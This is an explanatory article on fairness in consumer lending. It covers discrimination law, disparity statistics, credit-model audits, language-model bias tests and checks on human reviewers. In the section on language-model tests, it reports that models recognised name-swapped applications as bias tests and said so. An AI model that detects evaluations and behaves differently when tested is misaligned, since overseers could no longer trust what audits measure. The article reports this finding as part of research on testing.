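- It affects whether the applicant can repay, or whether repaying would cause her hardship.
- Someone other than the applicant can confirm it, or her records show it.
- Reviewers would give it the same weight for any other applicant with the same evidence.
- The law allows the lender to use it.

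The banker who rejected a whole sector fails the first condition because one default is weak evidence about the next customer. He probably fails the third too, since a colleague who didn't remember the default would have approved the same application. If the bank believes the sector is risky, it can compare default rates across several years and write a policy rule that applies to everyone.

The conditions also limit what a reviewer has to ask. Each circumstance usually involves one or two relevant financial facts and some irrelevant personal details.

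| Circumstance | What to establish | Possible evidence | What to leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parental leave | Date of return, hours, childcare costs | Employer's letter | Plans for more children |
| Irregular work | Longest run of quiet months, savings | Two years of statements, tax assessment | The reviewer's opinion of the trade |
| Benefits | Amount and end date | Award notice | The medical reason for the award |
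| Past illness | Present income, when missed payments stopped | Payslips, payment record | The diagnosis |
| Separation | Own income, maintenance, joint debts | Court order, statements, other bank's letter | The reason for the separation |
| Migration | Present income, repayments abroad | Employment contract, foreign lender's statement | Accent or ethnic origin |

The evidence must be easy enough to obtain that every applicant can provide it. For example, a foreign bank may take weeks to confirm an old loan, so the reviewer could instead accept two years of account statements that show the repayments. A lender that has accepted a type of document from one applicant should accept it from later applicants.

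### Benefits, health and postcodes

US lenders may not treat applicants worse because their income comes from public assistance, but they may consider how much an applicant receives and how long the payments are likely to continue. If a mother applies for a three-year loan and the public assistance she receives for her child ends in eight months, the reviewer can take the end date into account. The reviewer would have to look just as closely at an employee whose contract ends in eight months. Regulation B also bars the lender from assuming that a young woman will have children and lose income.

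Because EU lenders can't base credit assessments on health data, a reviewer should tell applicants who missed payments through illness that they need not send medical letters. The EU's credit directive also protects cancer survivors who take out insurance linked to a loan. According to the European Parliament's *Consumer credits* (2023), a summary of the directive, nobody may use their diagnosis for such a policy after a period that each member state sets, which can be no longer than 15 years from the end of treatment.

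Lenders can lawfully collect postcodes, but a postcode can be a proxy for ethnic origin. Finland's Non-Discrimination Ombudsman warned that judging applicants by where they live could allow indirect ethnic discrimination, according to the Finnish news service MTV Uutiset. Reviewers can make the same mistake without a model if they think of an address as being in a "bad area". A reviewer who wants to know an applicant's housing costs should check the actual rent in her tenancy agreement.

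### The Svea Ekonomi decision

The ombudsman's statement concerned a man in his thirties who tried to buy building materials online in July 2015. He lived in a sparsely populated part of Finland and spoke Finnish. The lender, Svea Ekonomi, refused him credit and at first said it did not have to give a reason. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination*, he had no recorded payment defaults, and the company had not asked about his income or looked into his finances.

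The company relied on a score from an outside supplier. The supplier calculated how common poor credit records were among people of the same sex, age, mother tongue and place of residence, and gave fewer points to groups where such records were more common. For example, if 8% of men and 5% of women had a recorded default, a man would get fewer points than a woman, although 92% of men had none. The applicant would have received the credit if he had been a woman or had spoken Swedish.

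On 21 March 2018, Finland's National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal prohibited the practice. *Algorithms in credit scoring* (2021), by Equinet, the European network of equality bodies, reports that the tribunal found direct multiple discrimination and gave the company six months to change its method or pay 100,000 euros. According to the FIN-FSA, the tribunal thought that lenders may never use gender and that age may be acceptable mainly when applied to young people. It considered the use of native language particularly reprehensible.

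Svea Ekonomi's country manager told MTV Uutiset that the company had assessed the individual as a whole, that residence was only one element, and that such scoring was very common in the industry. He also thought that no outside body should set a lender's criteria. According to Equinet, the ombudsman agreed that other lenders probably scored applicants the same way, but saw this as a reason for them to change. The company said it would appeal but did not.

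The score is hard to accept as an overall assessment when the company had no information about the man's income. But the tribunal also seems to have gone too far in its view, reported by AlgorithmWatch, that nobody can deduce ability to pay from place of residence, even with statistics. Default rates can differ between regions, so an address may improve a prediction slightly. The address still does not show what this man earned, and the law can forbid a factor that has some predictive value.

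The ruling still allows statistical scoring. The FIN-FSA explains that Finnish law generally permits it as a supplement to information about the applicant's own finances. Adding a human reviewer to Svea Ekonomi's process would have achieved little, because the file contained nothing about the applicant's finances. The company first had to ask him about his income and expenses.

A second case against the company concerned an upper age limit. In *The Data Protection Ombudsman ordered Svea Ekonomi to correct its practices* (2019), a press release republished by the European Data Protection Board, Finland's data protection authority states that age alone does not describe an applicant's solvency or willingness to pay. A lender with such a limit could refuse the couple with the severance pay because of their age, even if their pension easily covered the loan.

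In its 2026 review, eight years after the tribunal's decision, the FIN-FSA found that some other lenders had still not checked whether the criteria in their scoring models complied with equality law. The supervisor relied on the lenders' own answers, so the number that had not checked may be higher.

### When considering hardship means refusing

An applicant's circumstances can weigh against granting a loan. For example, a warehouse manager takes home 2,400 euros a month, spends 1,500 on essentials and has a score well above the cut-off. He applies for a loan with a monthly instalment of 220 euros. On the form, he mentions that he will work shorter hours from next month to look after his mother, which will reduce his pay to 1,600 euros. With the loan, he would then be 120 euros short every month.

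A reviewer who ignored the fall in the applicant's income would be approving a loan that he has just shown he cannot afford. The reviewer should decline the loan despite the passing score (a high-side override), or offer a smaller one if the applicant has room for it in his budget. He has only 100 euros left each month before any instalment, so even a small loan would leave him nothing for a car repair. The lender must base the decision on the fall in his income and should treat him the same way as someone who works shorter hours to study.

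The FIN-FSA's review suggests that lenders often miss such cases. Some omitted essential living costs from their calculations, and lenders did not always consider whether the applicant's income would continue. Both omissions make loans look more affordable than they are.

A serious objection to refusing him is that he lost the loan by telling the truth, while an applicant who said nothing about a similar change would have received it. If this becomes widely known, people may stop telling lenders about their circumstances, and reviewers will then also hear less about the pensions and new jobs that support an application. The lender can reduce the problem by asking every applicant about expected changes in income. It can also tell him what he could afford and when to apply again, and refer him to debt advice if he wanted the loan to pay other bills.

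### Arrears, credit limits and payment relief

Borrowers' circumstances keep changing after the lender pays out the loan. The same questions then apply to a missed payment or a lower credit limit: what has changed, how long will it last, and what can the borrower pay in the meantime?

A borrower with a monthly instalment of 220 euros falls ill, and her take-home pay drops from 2,300 to 1,700 euros a month for four months. Her essentials cost 1,600, so she can pay 100 euros. If the lender accepts that amount, she falls behind by 4 × 120 = 480 euros. Repaying this over the following year adds 40 euros to each instalment, apart from any extra interest. Once she is back at work, she can pay 260 euros and still have 440 left after essentials. If the lender insists on the full instalment during her illness, she has to miss it or go without essentials.

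The same relief would fail if her pay had fallen permanently. After four months she would still have only 100 euros available, but would owe 260. She would need a permanently lower instalment or help from a debt adviser. A reviewer therefore has to find out whether the change is temporary before choosing the relief, just as the outcome of the couple's application depended on the start date and amount of the pension.

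Credit limits are harder to judge because a cut can protect a customer or hurt her. Suppose a customer's card balance rises to 3,000 euros after a separation, and the system proposes cutting her limit from 5,000 to 3,200. She would be using 94% of her limit instead of 60%, which could lower her score with other lenders, and she could no longer pay a deposit on a flat with the card. But leaving the limit unchanged would let her borrow another 2,000 euros that she may be unable to repay. If she used the card for one-off moving costs and her salary covers her new rent, the lender can keep the limit at 5,000. If she is using it for groceries every month, a lower limit combined with an affordable repayment plan makes more sense.

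In the UK, the FCA's *Guidance for firms on the fair treatment of vulnerable customers* (2021) applies to all of these decisions. It defines vulnerable customers as people whose personal circumstances make them especially susceptible to harm, particularly if a firm does not take enough care. It groups the causes into health, life events, low resilience to financial or emotional shocks, and low capability, such as poor literacy or digital skills. Its examples include bereavement, erratic income, caring responsibilities and migration.

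In October 2020, during the pandemic, 53% of UK adults had at least one of these characteristics, up from 46% in February. The label "vulnerable" therefore fits about half the population, and a lender cannot work out from it what to do for a particular customer. The FCA advises firms not to use the word with customers and to concentrate on the harm customers might suffer. Firms do not have to follow each action in the guidance, but they must meet the underlying duty to treat customers fairly.

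Firms seem better at identifying these customers than at helping them. Tuahene (2026) reports in *FCA urges firms to be clearer about support for vulnerable customers* that when the FCA asked firms how they adapted their products and services, many described how they identified people with additional needs. The next employee to deal with the borrower who is ill could act on a note such as "accept 100 euros a month until June, then call about repaying the rest", but not on one that reads only "vulnerable: health".

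Under the guidance, firms should also record customers' needs where staff can find them, so that a borrower doesn't have to explain her illness on every call. These records can contain sensitive data, and the UK's financial and data protection regulators, the FCA and ICO (2026), issued a joint statement on how to handle them. According to MLex's *UK finance, privacy watchdogs outline rules for sharing data on vulnerable customers* (2026), firms may use and share sensitive data to support customers if they keep this lawful, limited and secure, with extra safeguards for profiling. A lender should therefore keep support notes separate from scoring data. Otherwise, a borrower's request for help could later lower her credit limit.

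### Applicants who explain themselves well

Confident applicants are more likely to request a review, and they can also have an advantage when a person with discretion considers their case. Two applicants may have the same severance pay and pension, but one writes a clear letter with supporting documents and the other says on the phone that he is "between things". The FCA recognises in its guidance that vulnerability can limit people's ability to represent their own interests, so the applicants who most need an exception may be the least likely to get one.

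Some evidence supports this concern. The FCA's 2025 review, *Firms' treatment of customers in vulnerable circumstances*, found many examples of good support. But according to Deloitte's *Vulnerable customers what lies ahead*, the FCA's consumer research also found that vulnerable customers had worse outcomes than others, especially when communicating with firms. The gap widened with each additional characteristic of vulnerability. These findings concern financial services in general, so they do not show how often lenders grant exceptions to different groups.

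A lender can reduce the advantage of applicants who are used to dealing with banks by asking for facts instead of waiting for a good explanation. For example, a lender might decline 40 applicants who will soon return from parental leave, half of whom are used to dealing with banks. If the lender's form doesn't ask about this, 16 of the experienced applicants and 4 of the others might mention their return. If three quarters of those who mention it can prove it and get the loan, the lender approves 12 experienced applicants and 3 others. With a simple question on the form and a list of accepted documents, 20 experienced applicants and 16 others might respond. At the same rate, the lender would approve 15 and 12 of them.

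Some people will still need help to answer. The FCA's guidance recommends offering customers several ways to get in touch and telling them that someone else can represent them. A debt adviser or a relative could send the pension notice for the man who is "between things". The reviewer should also judge the documents without giving credit for a well-written letter.

When the same exception comes up often, the lender can turn it into a rule. For example, the system could count a parent's normal salary from the date in the employer's letter and require savings to cover the months before that date. Every parent with such a letter would then get the same treatment without having to persuade a reviewer. Reviewers would have more time for cases that no rule covers, and the lender could compare how often applicants from different groups receive the remaining exceptions.

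If lenders abolished exceptions, they would treat the two men with severance pay equally by refusing both. They would also preserve an older advantage held by people with steady jobs and long credit histories, who rarely need exceptions.

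## Finding harms that single files do not show

Reviewers can make a defensible decision on every application while the lender treats one group worse than another. Suppose analysts review 6,000 referred applications, each from someone with a single late payment, and the rules allow them to approve or decline each one. They approve 3,000 of the 5,000 applicants born in the country (60%) and 450 of the 1,000 born abroad (45%). An auditor who opens any of the 550 refusals in the smaller group finds a late payment and a decision within the rules. The difference in approval rates appears only when someone counts the decisions by group.

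A fixed rule can have the same effect without any discretion. If a scorecard gives no points for loans repaid abroad, a reviewer who checks a refused immigrant's score will find that the points add up correctly.

### Approval ratios and chance

The simplest group statistic is the approval ratio, one group's approval rate divided by another's. Here it is 45 / 60 = 0.75. US employment regulators treat a ratio below 0.80 as a warning sign, a convention known as the four-fifths rule. The rule takes no account of sample size, so a lender also needs to know how easily chance could produce the gap. The usual test divides the gap by its standard error:

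z = (p₁ − p₂) / √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the approval rates, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants. The gap is 0.15 and its standard error is 0.0172, so z is about 8.7. If both groups had the same chance of approval, z would be above 2 or below −2 only about 5% of the time and would practically never reach 8.7.

A small lender with the same approval rates among 200 and 40 applicants also has a ratio of 0.75, but its z is only about 1.75. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 8% of the time, and six more approvals in the smaller group would close it. This evidence is too weak to justify the lender either reporting discrimination or declaring itself fair. If the rates and applicant numbers stay the same, combining two periods raises z to about 2.5.

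A high z makes chance an unlikely explanation but does not identify the cause. Suppose the analysts approve 75% of applicants with a permanent job and 30% of those without one, regardless of country of birth. If two thirds of the larger group and one third of the smaller have permanent jobs, the groups' approval rates are 60% and 45%. The lender has to ask whether a permanent job predicts repayment well enough to justify such a large difference.

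Lenders often try to answer such questions with a regression that adjusts for income, job and other inputs. This can detect analysts who treat similar applicants differently, but it cannot show that a model that never uses race or sex does not discriminate, as Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) explain in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*. Once the regression includes everything the model used, it will find no effect of the protected characteristic, even if one of those inputs works as a proxy for it.

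The approval ratio can also hide a problem when a lender approves nearly everyone. If it approves 98% of one group and 92% of another, the ratio is 0.94, yet people in the second group are refused four times as often.

### Four measures compared

| Measure | Comparison | What a gap suggests | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval ratio | Approval rates of two groups | One group gets less credit | Whether differences in risk explain it |
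| Calibration by group | Predicted and actual default rates in each group | The model misjudges one group's risk | Refused applicants; how well the model separates people within a group |
| Default rates near the cut-off | Defaults among barely approved borrowers | One group had to meet a stricter standard | Small samples; a wait of a year or more |
| Price relative to risk | Lender's return on loans to each group | One group pays too much for its risk | Refused applicants; whether loans are affordable |

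If a model estimates that each of 1,000 women has a 10% chance of default and only 80 of them default, it overestimates women's risk. The lender has probably overcharged some women and refused others whose true risk was acceptable.

A lender using a well-calibrated model can still refuse creditworthy applicants. Suppose 500 immigrants have a 4% chance of default and another 500 have a 16% chance, but nothing in their thin credit files distinguishes the two groups. The model estimates 10% for all 1,000, which is correct on average. A lender with a cut-off of 9% then refuses everyone, including the 500 whose chance of default is 4%.

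Average default rates are a poor guide to the approval standard each group had to meet. A lender might estimate every borrower's risk of default perfectly and approve everyone whose risk is below 10%. If most approved borrowers in one group have a risk near 3% and most in another have a risk near 8%, the second group will default more often even though both faced the same cut-off. Economists call this the problem of inframarginality, because the average includes borrowers who were never close to refusal.

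Comparing only borrowers who just met the cut-off reduces the problem but leaves few loans. If 45 of 500 such borrowers in the larger group default (9%) and 5 of 100 in the smaller group do (5%), the lender may have held the smaller group to a stricter standard, but a difference this size could also be due to chance (z is about 1.6).

Comparing the price of loans with their risk requires data on all the loans. Suppose two groups each take 100 one-year loans of the same size at 12% interest, and the lender recovers nothing after a default. Four borrowers default in the first group and two in the second. The lender earns 0.96 × 1.12 − 1 = 7.5% on the first group and 9.8% on the second. An interest rate of 9.7% would have earned it 7.5% on the second group too, so those borrowers paid about 2.3 percentage points too much for their risk compared with the first group.

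### How lenders test without recorded race

US lenders generally may not ask applicants for their race or sex unless the loan is a mortgage. Many estimate race with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines an applicant's surname with the area where she lives:

P(group | surname, area) ∝ P(group | surname) × P(area | group)

Suppose half the people with an applicant's surname are Black and half are white, and her neighbourhood is home to 0.03% of all Black residents and 0.01% of all white residents. Multiplying the surname and neighbourhood figures for each group gives a ratio of three to one, so BISG estimates a 75% chance that she is Black. Her application then counts as 0.75 in the totals for Black applicants and 0.25 in the totals for white applicants.

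Mistakes in these estimates usually make gaps look smaller. If a fifth of the people in each estimated group really belong to the other, true approval rates of 60% and 45% appear as 57% and 48%. The measured ratio is then 0.84 instead of 0.75, and the lender seems to pass the four-fifths test. Coots and colleagues cite evidence that using inferred race can lead researchers to substantially underestimate racial disparities.

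For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and vendors about how US lenders carry out such tests. Lenders typically begin with the model's inputs. Some sort these into a red list of banned inputs, a yellow list of inputs that need further analysis, and a green list of inputs with a clear relationship to credit. The models that affect customers most directly then go through a full test of how outcomes differ between groups. One engineer said these tests mostly looked at race and sex, although the law also covers other characteristics.

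One lawyer's institution compared each group's predicted default rate with its historical rate, and treated the model as low risk if it did not widen the existing gap between groups. This comparison gives weak reassurance because the historical rate covers only people who received loans. Also, if the lender used to overcharge a group, the higher instalments may have caused some of that group's defaults.

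Many lenders also keep the people who build models away from data on race and sex, so that nobody can put these characteristics into a model. At some lenders, the builders could not even see the test results. One engineer described colleagues who were told to change a model but could not find out what was wrong with it. Some lenders now let the builders test their best model once they have finished it, or give them a tool that reports disparities without revealing anyone's race.

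### An audit of a fully automated lender

Coots and colleagues tested price relative to risk at a large US online lending platform that approved and priced personal loans without human involvement. Their data covered 79,251 three-year loans from 2019, including every monthly repayment, and 125,345 applications from 2021 to 2023. They also had all the inputs to the platform's risk model, which outside researchers rarely see. The platform had estimated race using BISG and gender from first names.

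The main measure was the internal rate of return, the annual discount rate at which the repayments are worth as much as the money lent. Loans to white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers returned between 8.3% and 8.8% a year, while loans to Black borrowers returned 7.7%. Loans to women returned 9.1% and loans to men 8.3%. Relative to their risk, women therefore paid too much, and Black borrowers paid less than others.

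Differences in risk did not explain why loans to Black borrowers and men earned lower returns. The platform set higher target returns for riskier loans, and these groups were among the riskier ones, so their loans should have earned slightly more. The gaps also remained when the researchers estimated returns as if everyone had taken the first offer, which suggests they did not arise because these groups were better at shopping around and accepted only cheap offers.

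The most likely cause was poor calibration. The platform withheld its risk scores, so the researchers trained their own model on the same inputs, without race or gender. Their model underestimated Black borrowers' risk and slightly overestimated women's risk. The platform's interest rates were consistent with this, because at any given rate Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers, and women less often than men.

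Adding race and gender to the model corrected the errors but hardly changed its overall accuracy. The usual measure, AUC, rose only from 0.665 to 0.667. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random borrower who repays. A lender that judged the model by AUC alone would not have noticed that its predictions were wrong for whole groups.

The corrected model would have lowered approval rates by 3 percentage points for Black applicants and 0.5 for men, and raised them by 1.5 for women. Average interest rates would have risen by 0.8 points for Black borrowers and 0.3 for men. US law forbids this remedy because it uses race and gender in lending decisions. The lender could look for lawful inputs that close the gap, but the researchers do not know which ones would work. They propose that regulators use the return test to find lenders that need closer examination,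 since the test needs only repayment data and estimated demographics.

The audit did not establish whether the platform approved applicants fairly. A lender could refuse half of all qualified Black applicants at random and price the remaining loans correctly, and the return test would not detect the refusals. The results also come from one company and rely on inferred race. A low return for the lender is not always good for the borrower, because some of the shortfall on loans to Black borrowers comes from defaults, which damage credit records and may follow months of hardship.

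### What lenders cannot learn from their own loans

Three of the four measures depend on repayment, which lenders observe only for approved applicants. *Hidden Tails* (2026) shows how much repayment data can be missing from LendingClub's public records. The platform issued loans for 53,367 of 390,644 applications from 2012 and rejected the other 337,277. It made no loans to the 180,903 applicants with credit scores below 660. No statistical method can determine from these records alone how those applicants would have repaid.

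Lenders often build and test their models on approved borrowers as if those borrowers represented all applicants, which makes a model look better than it is. In *Fighting Sampling Bias*, Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) measured the problem with data from a lender that had, unusually, approved some loans at random. Reject inference, which fills in likely outcomes for refused applicants, improved the models only modestly. Correcting the estimate of a model's performance helped more, and using the corrected estimate to choose how many applicants to accept raised profit by about 8%.

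Human overrides can make the gap harder to repair. If analysts decline people because of a court judgment that is missing from the scoring data, the approved borrowers differ from the refused ones in a way the model cannot correct for. A lender that stores the analyst's reason as data can at least account for it later.

Missing outcomes can also keep a group excluded. In *Escaping the Subprime Trap in Algorithmic Lending*, Bouyamourn and Tolbert (2025) model two groups who earn a lender the same average return. A mainstream bank wrongly believes that returns from the minority group vary more, and its risk limits forbid lending to them. Because it never lends to them, it never discovers the mistake, and they borrow from a more expensive lender instead. A temporary subsidy or partial guarantee would let the bank make enough loans to learn the true risk. This theoretical result assumes that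 both groups are equally good customers.

### Second looks and small random approvals

A lender in South Africa tested whether it was refusing people it should have accepted. For *Expanding Credit Access*, Karlan and Zinman (2007) had its loan officers divide refused applicants into clearly unsuitable and marginal ones. The marginal group had 787 people, according to the research organisation Innovations for Poverty Action. For a random share of them, the officer's computer displayed an instruction to approve the loan.

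Officers' pay gave them a reason to avoid risk. They followed the instruction in only 53% of these cases, although managers had told them always to do so, and so the repayment records leave out the applicants whom officers refused twice. The researchers could still measure the effect on borrowers fairly by comparing everyone whose file received the instruction with everyone whose file did not.

The extra loans seem to have been profitable, though much less so than ordinary ones. Six to twelve months later, people in the second-look group had higher incomes, went hungry less often and were more likely to have kept their jobs, but they also reported more depression and stress. Most loans lasted four months at an annual rate of 200%, and the median loan was $127, so the results may not carry over to a four-year loan in Germany.

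The example lender from earlier sections could run a similar test on the 600 applicants it declines each month who pass the affordability check but have an estimated default risk of about 13%. If it approves 30 of them at random each month, it can expect to lose 180 euros per loan, or 5,400 euros a month. After a year it will have made 360 loans, and once these have all run for 12 months, it can compare the number of defaults with the model's prediction of about 47. If only 29 borrowers default, the true risk is near 8%, and the lender has been refusing profitable customers.

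A year of such loans still provides little information about small groups. If 60 of the 360 borrowers were born abroad, their default rate has a standard error of more than four percentage points. Choosing extra people because of their origin could itself be unlawful discrimination, so the lender would have to run the test for longer. In the EU, the lender may include only applicants whose assessments indicate that they are likely to repay as agreed. It can randomly select other applicants for a second review, which may uncover evidence that justifies a loan.

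### Searching for a less discriminatory model

Once a lender has found a gap that chance does not explain, it can look for another model that serves its business equally well with a smaller gap. *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025) describes three steps in a US disparate impact case. The claimant shows unequal outcomes, the lender gives a business justification, and the claimant may respond with a less discriminatory alternative, such as a model of this kind. Federal regulators no longer apply this test under Regulation B, but it still applies to housing loans.

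Such alternatives often exist because many models can be almost equally accurate and still disagree about individual applicants. Suppose the lender with approval rates of 60% and 45% finds a model that approves 59.4% of the larger group and 51% of the smaller group.

| | Original model | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Approved in the larger group | 3,000 of 5,000 | 2,970 of 5,000 |
| Approved in the smaller group | 450 of 1,000 | 510 of 1,000 |
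| Approval ratio | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Defaults | 138 | 143 |
| Profit | €1,242,000 | €1,230,000 |

The profit figures use the earlier margin of 600 euros and loss of 5,400 euros. The alternative reduces the lender's profit by 12,000 euros, or about 1%, and 60 more people in the smaller group get a loan. Whether it counts as equally good depends on how much profit the lender is willing to lose.

Most lenders in the interviews by Black and colleagues searched for fairer models by removing one input at a time and retraining. A few generated thousands of models and chose the fairest one that performed within 1% or 2% of the best. Executives could reject the result, and some model builders argued that even a difference of 0.000001 in the AUC was meaningful. Two participants found this inconsistent, and one pointed out that lenders let a model's performance slip by 2.5% or 5% over time before they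 retrain it.

Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) examine two common objections in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*. Lenders may say that a smaller gap always costs accuracy. This is true only for models that are already extremely accurate. Laufer and colleagues measure a model's usefulness as the share of good borrowers it approves minus λ times the share of bad borrowers it approves, where λ sets the weight of bad loans. An alternative with no gap and the same usefulness can exist whenever the original scores no higher than

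U* = 1 − min(n₁/n₊, λn₂/n₋) × (b₁ − b₂)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two groups, b₁ and b₂ are the shares of each group who would repay, and n₊ and n₋ are the total numbers of good and bad borrowers. If the groups have 5,000 and 1,000 members, of whom 90% and 80% would repay, and λ is 1, then there are 5,300 good borrowers and 700 bad ones, and the limit U* is 1 − (5,000/5,300) × 0.1, or about 0.91. A model that approves 80% of the good borrowers and 40% of the bad ones scores 0.40, far below that limit. The formula requires knowing in advance who will repay, so it shows that the trade-off is avoidable in principle but does not provide a usable model.

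Finding the least discriminatory model can be impractically hard, but a lender with full information about the population could efficiently find one that comes very close. This is a reply to the other objection, that the search would never end. Simple methods can also help in practice. Laufer and colleagues retrained a model on up to 100 random resamples of a standard income dataset and picked the version with the smallest gap between groups. On fresh data, the gap was smaller on average and the model was no less useful. They did not run this test on loans.

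There are better arguments against a strict duty. A claimant can nearly always build a model after the fact that looks fairer and more accurate on existing data, even if it would fail on new applicants. Laufer and colleagues therefore want courts to ask whether the alternative could reasonably be expected to perform as well in future. Lenders also fear that using race to choose between models is itself disparate treatment. One institution limited how often its model builders could run the disparity tool, because repeated runs might amount to using race indirectly.

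Narrowing an approval gap can also conflict with estimating risk accurately. At the platform that Coots and colleagues audited, the model already underestimated Black borrowers' risk. Using the same model to approve more of these borrowers would have narrowed any approval gap, but might have led to more defaults. A lender that chooses a model only for its approval ratio could therefore harm the people it means to help.

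The main argument for requiring lenders to search for less discriminatory models is that they rarely do so otherwise. In interviews before the 2026 rule on disparate impact, participants told Black and colleagues that their programmes existed more because of regulators' examinations than because of lawsuits. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that the law already requires this search. A duty to conduct and document a reasonable search seems easier to defend than a duty to find the best possible model. The lender would decide in advance how much profit it would accept losing, test candidate models on data not used to build them, and check calibration and affordability as well as approvals.

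### Tests of language models with invented applicants

Some lenders now have language models read files or recommend decisions, and researchers test these models by changing only the applicant's name. For *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) wrote 12 loan applications and varied the name on each to suggest a white, Black or Hispanic man or woman. The models approved or declined each application and chose an interest tier from 1 to 5. Some prompts asked for a direct decision, while others asked the model to reason first, to imagine a panel discussion or to say whether it wanted more information.

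The researchers had to correct their first result, which had looked like bias, because chance explained almost all of it. They had compared the gap between the highest and lowest of six group scores with the gap between two repeated answers to the same prompt, and found the first was about 2.4 times as large. But the highest and lowest of six random numbers are normally about 2.25 times as far apart as two random numbers.

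After this correction, none of the ten lending tests found a consistent difference between the groups. They covered two models, the commercial Haiku and the older, open-weight Llama 3.1 8B. The lowest approval ratio in lending was 0.85. Four of the hiring tests found a small difference, and in all four the names of white men scored lowest.

*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on the same applications, using 40 pairs of first names and surnames. The models rated applicants, approved or declined them, or ranked them four at a time. Across 40,726 requests in lending, hiring and medical triage, none of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. In lending, though, the ranking test was too imprecise to rule out a penalty as large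 as one reported in an earlier study.

The order in which applicants were listed affected their rank about as much as any name did. Those listed first gained 0.11 places on average, so a lender that has a model rank several applicants at once should shuffle them. Models also detected obvious tests. When four applications differed only in the name, the models ranked them equal every time and, when asked later, usually described the task as a test for bias. The researchers had to hide the comparison among applications of varying quality to get an informative ranking.

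A mortgage test of Gemma-3-12B in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) found similar approval rates for typically Black and typically white names at each credit score. A version from an earlier training stage approved every application regardless of risk. It would have had a perfect approval ratio of 1 between the two groups while approving loans for people who could not repay.

Tests with invented applicants provide good evidence of whether a name changes the decision when everything else stays the same, but little evidence about real lenders. Twelve applications cannot represent a lender's customers, and in a single run one changed decision moves a group's approval rate by more than eight percentage points. The names suggest social class as well as race. Invented borrowers never repay or default, so these tests cannot measure calibration or whether a price matches the risk.

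Tests that change only an applicant's name also hold constant the inputs through which most of the harms described here arise. A model that ignored names would still make different decisions for an immigrant with a thin credit file and a native-born applicant with a long one. A lender can make the name test more useful by running it on copies of its own applications, with its own prompts and documents, before it uses a language model in lending decisions. It still has to measure approvals, prices and defaults by group among its real applicants.

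## Checking the reviewers and stopping the system

A gap in approval rates can come from the model or from the staff who review its recommendations, so a lender has to check both. The Financial Stability Board's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) advises financial institutions to track when staff override a system and to look for patterns. According to the Board, oversight is meaningful when people have enough ability, authority and incentive to intervene.

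### What an override rate can hide

A lender needs separate rates for low-side overrides, as a share of applicants below the cut-off, and high-side overrides, as a share of applicants above it.

Neither rate shows whether the overrides were right. Suppose two teams each review 1,000 recommendations, 50 of which are wrong, and each team overrides 50, a rate of 5%. The first team overrides 40 wrong recommendations and 10 right ones, which leaves 20 wrong decisions. The second overrides 5 wrong ones and 45 right ones, which leaves 90 wrong decisions.

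An override rate close to zero can mean that staff confirm whatever the system recommends, or that the model is good and the files contain nothing new. A high rate can mean that reviewers are careless, or that they have noticed a fault, such as the model now counting pensions as zero. For AI agents, the Financial Stability Board suggests investigating both staff who approve every recommendation and overrides that point to a pervasive fault in the system, which also makes sense for a credit model.

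Time per file is easy to record but easy to misread. A reviewer who finishes 24 files in eight hours averages 20 minutes per file, but she may have spent 39 minutes on each of the first 12 and confirmed the other 12 in the last 12 minutes. Reviewers who know the lender times them can also leave a file open over lunch. The lender learns more if it also records which documents the reviewer opened and whether she contacted the applicant.

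Agreement between reviewers can look better than it is when most files end in a refusal. Suppose two people independently review the same 200 files, each declines 90% of them, and they agree on 86%. They would agree on 82% by chance alone (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ the agreement expected by chance, so κ is (0.86 − 0.82) / 0.18, or 0.22 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. At least one reviewer approved 34 of the applicants, but both approved only six. For the other 28, the outcome would have depended on which reviewer handled the file. High agreement doesn't prove good judgement, because two people who both follow the score will agree nearly every time.

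### Planted test files

A planted test file is an invented or altered application for which the lender knows the right answer. Some should contain a fault, such as a debt listed twice or a benefit payment the system missed. Others should have a correct recommendation, because otherwise a reviewer who overrides everything would get a perfect score.

These tests measure how often reviewers reverse wrong recommendations and how often they overturn right ones. The value of review depends on both rates. If a team corrects 28 of 40 faulty files, its correction rate is 70%, with a 95% interval of about 55% to 82%. From this, a lender can tell whether the team's rate is closer to 70% or to 30%, but can learn little about one reviewer who saw five of the files.

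When a reviewer phones the test applicant or her employer, a colleague has to answer and supply the documents. The lender must also make sure that an approved test file pays out no money, triggers no credit bureau enquiry and is left out of the approval statistics. Reviewers may recognise the test files if they are too similar. The files also contain only the faults that somebody thought to include, so a team could find every duplicate debt and still refuse another applicant because he is living on severance pay.

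### A log of 120 overrides

Checking reviewers' decisions against the outcomes of real loans takes longer. Suppose reviewers at a small lender saw 3,000 applicants below its cut-off in one year and approved 120 of them. The lender then waited 12 months to see who defaulted.

| | Group A | Group B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants below the cut-off | 2,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Approved by override | 100 (5%) | 20 (2%) | 120 (4%) |
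| Defaulted | 8 | 1 | 9 (7.5%) |

The 120 override loans are too few to show that such overrides can be expected to make a profit. Their default rate of 7.5% is below the break-even rate of 10%, but the 95% interval runs from about 4% to 14%. With the earlier margin of 600 euros per repaid loan and loss of 5,400 per default, the loans earned 18,000 euros, but their expected result could be anything from a gain of about 43,000 to a loss of about 29,000. If the default rate stayed at 7.5%, the lender would need roughly 550 such loans to rule out a rate of 10%. That would take four and a half years, and the lender would probably have replaced the model by then.

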